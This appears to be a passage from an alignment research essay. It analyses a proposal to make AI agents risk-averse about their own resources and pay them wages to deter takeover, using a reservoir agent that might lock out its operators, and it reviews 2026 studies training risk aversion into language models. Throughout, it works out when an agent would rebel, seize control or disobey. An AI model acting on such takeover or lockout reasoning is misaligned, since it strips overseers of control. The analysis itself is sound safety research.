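*Open Problems with Myopia* discusses a further safeguard, called decoupling, in which overseers judge an action from a state of mind that the action hasn't affected. But they have to learn something about the action to judge it. In an example adapted from Richard Ngo, an agent plans to write a novel full of propaganda in favour of AI. The overseers can't predict the novel's effects without reading the propaganda, and reading it may win them over. The same problem would arise with a reservoir agent's report on why the operators should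 go home.

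## Risk aversion about the agent's own resources

The designs discussed so far change which causes of variance count, or how far ahead the agent looks. A designer could instead choose the quantity whose variance counts. For example, an agent might avoid gambles with its own money and computing power but be indifferent to variance in anything else.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes training AI systems to have this attitude, as a safeguard in case a system ends up with goals its developers didn't intend. Such a system may have little to lose by rebelling. Developers could change that by paying it for its work and letting it spend the money as it likes, subject to some vetting. But a risk-neutral system with a 50% chance of taking over the universe, by its own estimate, would cooperate only in return for more than half of it, while a risk-averse one would accept far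 less.

They recommend exponential utility, the constant absolute risk aversion introduced earlier, in the form

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

Here w is the agent's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and α sets how risk-averse it is. Utility can never exceed 1, so beyond a certain point more money makes almost no difference. In their main example α is 0.01. The agent gives rebellion a 50% chance of success and thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating. A failed rebellion or a broken promise leaves it with nothing. It cooperates, however large the prize for a successful rebellion, if

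0.51 · (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This requires a payment of about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day if the agent discounts future payments at 10% a year.

The proposal doesn't distinguish between causes of variance. If the operators' choices make the reservoir's income vary without affecting the agent's own wealth, the agent's aversion to financial risk gives it no reason to interfere. If their choices do affect its wealth, the agent treats the resulting variance the same way as variance caused by rain.

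### Background risk and the price of removing it

According to Thornley and MacAskill, one advantage of exponential utility is that the agent's choices don't depend on background risk. If X is the outcome of an option and Y is independent noise, their certainty equivalents add:

CE(X + Y) = CE(X) + CE(Y)

Adding the same noise to every option therefore changes every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. This helps with training because developers can tell whether a choice shows the right degree of risk aversion without knowing how much money the agent thinks it has or expects to earn.

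But the agent isn't indifferent to background risk. The noise cancels only if every option contains it. If one option removes Y, then CE(Y) appears on only one side of the comparison, and the agent will pay up to −CE(Y) for that option. For an even chance of gaining or losing $100, with α = 0.01, that is

−CE(Y) = 100 · ln[(e + 1/e)/2] ≈ $43

The agent would pay this amount at any level of wealth, whether the swing came from the stock market or from a manager's decisions.

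With a smaller α, the problem arises at larger stakes. At α = 0.000001, the agent would pay only half a cent to remove the $100 swing, but about $434,000 to remove a swing of $1 million. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that the payment needed to prevent rebellion would then be about $3.94 million, which they think could still be affordable for a very capable system. Raising α above about 0.07 causes a different problem, because the agent would then rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

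### What the reservoir agent is paid for

The agent's motive for lockout depends on its contract. The following contracts are extensions of the reservoir example, with α = 0.01.

If the returns are in dollars and the agent keeps all of them, lockout and bypass are each worth $93.0 to it, compared with $90.2 for waiting, $87.5 for the reserve and $87.2 for the spillway. It therefore locks the operators out or builds the bypass. If the owner pays it a flat wage instead, its wealth is the same whatever it does, so its risk aversion gives it no reason to lock anyone out or to open the spillway.

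If the agent receives a share of the returns, its best choice depends on the amounts at stake. An agent that receives less than about 63% of the returns waits. But if each unit in the example stands for $1,000, lockout is the best choice even with a 1% share. Lockout is then worth about $817, compared with $724 for the reserve and $537 for waiting.

Thornley and MacAskill have a better contract in mind. They note that hedge funds employ traders who are risk-averse about their own money, then design salaries and bonuses that encourage them to take risks with the fund's. For training, they derive a payment rule that does this exactly. In a single period, for an agent that starts with nothing, the rule reduces to

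P = −(1/α) · ln(1 − βR)

where R is the return and β sets the size of the payments. With β = 0.005, returns of 40, 80, 120 and 160 earn the agent about $22, $51, $92 and $161. The payments rise faster than the returns, by just enough to offset the falling value of each extra dollar. The agent's expected utility is then proportional to the average return, so it waits and leaves the operators alone.

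This proposal removes the motive for lockout by making the agent risk-neutral about the reservoir. An owner who wanted the agent to guard against floods would have to pay it more for steadier returns, which would restore the motive because lockout makes returns steadier. The proposal can therefore make an agent cautious about rebelling and risk-neutral about its task, but it doesn't explain how to get one that manages the reservoir cautiously and still respects its operators.

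A wage can also deter a lockout because the agent could lose the wage if it is caught. Suppose the operators' decisions could raise or lower the agent's own wealth by $100, and the agent can pay $5 to lock them out. If the owner finds out, the operators return and the agent loses a wage worth $394. An agent that is otherwise certain of its wage won't risk the lockout if the chance of discovery is above about 0.6%. If the agent thinks there is only a 51% chance that the owner will pay, that threshold rises to about 22%. So a credible wage is a strong deterrent, but only against actions that the owner has forbidden and can detect.

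### Taking over to reduce long-run variance

Restricting risk aversion to resources is difficult because an agent usually wants money for what it can buy. If an agent values only paperclips and can always turn a dollar into one more paperclip, then being risk-averse about dollars means being risk-averse about paperclips too, unless the agent misunderstands prices or acts against its own goal. Thornley and MacAskill rely on this connection when they conjecture that training an agent to be risk-averse about real resources will also shape its attitude to whatever it ultimately values. This is one reason they would pay the agent in money instead of points.

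But the agent then has a reason to dislike anything that makes the long-run number of paperclips unpredictable, including people. Thornley and MacAskill raise this objection themselves. Spending even a small payment would slightly change where people are at particular times, and eventually which children are born, what jobs they do and which companies they found. Cooperation would therefore be a gamble over paperclips, whether or not the agent received its payment, and so would a failed rebellion. After a successful takeover, however, the agent would control everyone, so human decisions would no longer add much variance to the total.

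They reply with a calculation in which the agent's utility from p paperclips is 1 − exp(−0.01p) and a successful takeover produces 1,000 paperclips for certain. As before, rebellion has a 50% chance of success and cooperation has a 51% chance of payment. Without noise, the agent cooperates if the payment is worth at least 392.95 paperclips.

Now add an independent copy of the same random variable, Y, to every outcome except a successful takeover. Define

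M = E[exp(−αY)]

which grows as the noise gets worse. The agent cooperates if

M · [0.49 + 0.51 · exp(−αx)] < 0.5 · M + 0.5 · exp(−1,000α)

The left side covers cooperating without payment and with it. The right side covers a failed rebellion and a successful one. Rearranging gives

exp(−αx) < 0.01/0.51 + 0.5 · exp(−1,000α) / (0.51 · M)

The last term shrinks towards zero as M grows but never becomes negative. A payment that satisfies the inequality without that term is therefore enough for any amount of noise. That payment is worth 100 · ln 51 ≈ 393.18 paperclips, only 0.23 more than before.

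Once the payment is large enough, more noise lowers the value of rebellion more than the value of cooperation, even though only a takeover can remove the noise. Half of all takeover attempts fail, and a failed attempt leaves the agent in a noisy world with no payment. Cooperation leaves it in that position 49% of the time. In the other 51%, it has a payment that makes a bad outcome less severe.

If q is the chance of payment and s is the chance of a successful takeover, the payment that covers any amount of noise is

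x = (1/α) · ln[q / (q − s)]

### Where the reply could fail

The algebra is sound, and the result doesn't depend on how many paperclips a takeover would produce, but it requires q to be greater than s. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that extremely powerful systems might not meet this condition. A much weaker agent might not meet it either if the act of control is small and easy. For example, if an agent that holds the gate passwords is 99% sure that a lockout would work, it would need to be more than 99% sure of being paid for leaving the operators alone. If it were 99.5% sure of being paid, about $529 would be enough, but if it were only 98% sure, no amount would be.

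The calculation also assumes that the noise is equally bad after cooperation and after a failed rebellion. The following tests of that assumption go beyond their appendix. Let M_C be the value of M after cooperation and M_F its value after a failed rebellion. When success contributes almost nothing to the calculation, as here, some payment can prevent rebellion only if

0.49 · M_C < 0.5 · M_F

M_C can therefore be at most about 2% larger than M_F. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1,000 paperclips after a failed rebellion, a standard deviation of 1,000.3 after cooperation is enough to make the agent rebel, however large the payment it is offered. The payment can't help in the 49% of cases where the agent doesn't receive it, and exponential utility puts enormous weight on the worst of those cases.

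There is little reason to expect the two amounts of noise to be so nearly equal. A failed rebellion might lead governments to shut down AI systems and supervise factories more closely, which could make paperclip production steadier. Or it might cause a political upheaval that makes production less steady, and the case for cooperation would then be stronger than Thornley and MacAskill claim. There is more room for error if the agent has greater trust that it will be paid. If it is 99% sure of payment and still gives rebellion a 50% chance, the standard deviation after cooperation could be as high as about 1,038.

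Extra noise that occurs only when the agent is paid is less of a problem, because a larger payment can offset it. If spending the money raised the standard deviation from 1,000 to 1,100 only in those cases, the agent would want a payment worth about 1,443 paperclips instead of 393. That is still modest, though the increase is much larger than 0.23.

### Taking over to prevent a catastrophe

An agent might also take over to prevent a disaster. In another of Thornley and MacAskill's examples, the agent's score is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. With α = 0.01, it would give up a near-certain gain of blue paperclips, however large, to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

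Suppose there is a 20% chance of a disaster that produces 2,000 red paperclips, and only a successful takeover would prevent it. Rebellion, with its 50% chance of success, reduces the risk to 10%, while cooperation leaves it at 20%. The agent still cooperates for $394, because it can spend the money on 394 blue paperclips even if the disaster happens. That makes the disaster only about a fiftieth as bad by its own measure. With a 51% chance of payment, cooperation leaves a 9.8% chance of a disaster without this relief, slightly less than the 10% under rebellion. The payment must be more than

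(1/α) · ln[0.102 / (0.10 − 0.098)] ≈ $393

where 0.102 is the chance that a disaster happens and the agent also receives its payment.

This assumes that the disaster doesn't affect the payment. If the disaster lowered the chance of payment from 51% to 49%, the chance of a disaster without relief would be 10.2%, and no payment, however large, would stop the agent from rebelling. A war or the collapse of the company could easily reduce the chance of payment by more than that. If each dollar bought only a tenth as many paperclips during the disaster, the agent would want ten times the payment.

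The same concern could make an agent disobey orders. Thornley and MacAskill estimate that an agent with a 90% chance of receiving and spending its payment during a catastrophe would follow instructions that made a catastrophe up to about ten times more likely. If the original risk is tiny, an instruction could easily increase it by more than that. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising human welfare. An agent with that goal might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a small chance of something worse. They prefer goals based on following instructions within constraints, so that serious disobedience would count as a catastrophe. The agent's goal, rather than its attitude to resources, then constrains how it treats people.

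### Training on small gambles

Developers can't safely offer a system real chances to take over the world during training, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope that its risk aversion carries over to very large ones.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues tested this mainly on Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba. The training gambles had prizes of up to $100. The hardest test offered a choice between a safe option, labelled "Cooperate", and a gamble for an astronomical amount of resources. Before training, the model chose "Cooperate" about 2% of the time.

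| Training method | How it works | Rate of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns from worked answers | About 70% |
| Tie training | As above, but in some questions two or three options are equally good | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | The model learns to favour the better of two answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | Researchers adjust the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

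A conference abstract for *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives somewhat different rates of 65%, 67% and 46% for the first three methods. It also reports that activation steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma models but better on Llama.

The attitude carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from Google and Meta. Even with the best methods, the model chose the gamble about 30% of the time, which they consider too often for a reliable safeguard. They had more success training a separate model to recognise risk-averse reasoning, which it scored above the alternatives in 99.6% of comparisons.

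Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, taught risk aversion as part of a model's character. They wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse agent, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and specified exponential utility with α = 0.01. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model with one of these descriptions in its instructions. The student model answered open-ended questions about decisions under uncertainty, and training moved its answers closer to what the teacher would have said. The researchers left two-option menus with numerical probabilities out of the training, so the student had never practised the format of the main test.

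The researchers tried 12 descriptions on each of four models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Google's Gemma family. On the standard menus, the Gemma students nearly matched their teachers, while the Qwen students improved much less. But when the researchers altered the format, for example by putting the decision inside a longer task or making the model act through a software tool, the best students on the two Qwen models chose the right action 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on menus. On Gemma, the menu-trained models did as well or better.

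The larger Gemma student was also too cautious on every question meant to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. In the proposal, excessive caution can lead an agent to steal small sums, so more risk aversion isn't always safer.

### Attitudes to other people's money

Language models have risk attitudes even without this training. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured them in nine models by finding each model's certainty equivalent for gambles with even odds.

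In one experiment, the average value of the gamble rose from $10 to $10 million. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% of the average to avoid the smallest gamble and about 15% to avoid the largest. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that share rose from roughly zero to 8%. Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout.

These results do not resemble the proposed target. For the same gambles, an agent with α = 0.01 would give up about 1% at $10 and almost 50% at $10 million. Exponential utility would fit Claude Opus 5 only if α were about 0.04 for the smallest gamble and 0.00000013 for the largest. The model's risk aversion increases with the stakes, but far too slowly for a small fixed payment to outweigh an enormous prize.

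Another experiment asked the models to choose on behalf of themselves, a person or another AI. The gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, and a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 counted as risk-neutral. Five of the nine models treated the beneficiaries differently:

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
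| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

All five were most cautious when choosing for a person, while the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, made no meaningful distinction. Extra caution with a person's money may suit someone who wants it handled carefully, but the proposal needs the opposite arrangement, in which the agent is very cautious with its own resources and adopts whatever attitude to a user's money its payments encourage. When the researchers told the models that their tokens would determine something of value, such as extra processors, most of the reliable changes were towards greater caution.

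Training can also make a model more cautious about quantities other than its own resources. Zhang and colleagues found that risk aversion learned from money carried over partly to computing time, lives saved and money for a user. Dhoot and colleagues found that it transferred strongly to computing time in the Gemma models, and more weakly to lives and to other people's money. The proposal needs the transfer to computing time, which is a resource the agent could own. But the design is meant to limit caution to the agent's own resources, so transfer to lives and other people's money is a problem. An agent that is risk-averse about lives saved has a reason to reduce variance in what happens to people, even when its own wealth isn't at stake.

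Dhoot and colleagues also used questionnaires to look for side effects. The largest consistent change outside risk attitudes was a stronger preference for immediate reward, which appeared in all four cases. The models' inclination to seek power changed only modestly. This is somewhat reassuring, but a questionnaire about power doesn't show whether a model would take a decision away from someone to make its own income safer. Mikaelson and colleagues likewise warn that choices between lotteries may not predict how a model behaves as an agent.

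None of these experiments gave a model the chance to reduce variance by controlling people. A simple additional test would give the model an even chance of gaining or losing $100 and let it pay $30 to remove the risk. In one version the risk would come from the weather, and in the other from a colleague's decision that the payment would prevent. An agent with α = 0.01 and no other relevant goals would pay in both versions, because it would pay up to about $43 to remove the risk. A designer would want it to pay only when the risk comes from the weather.
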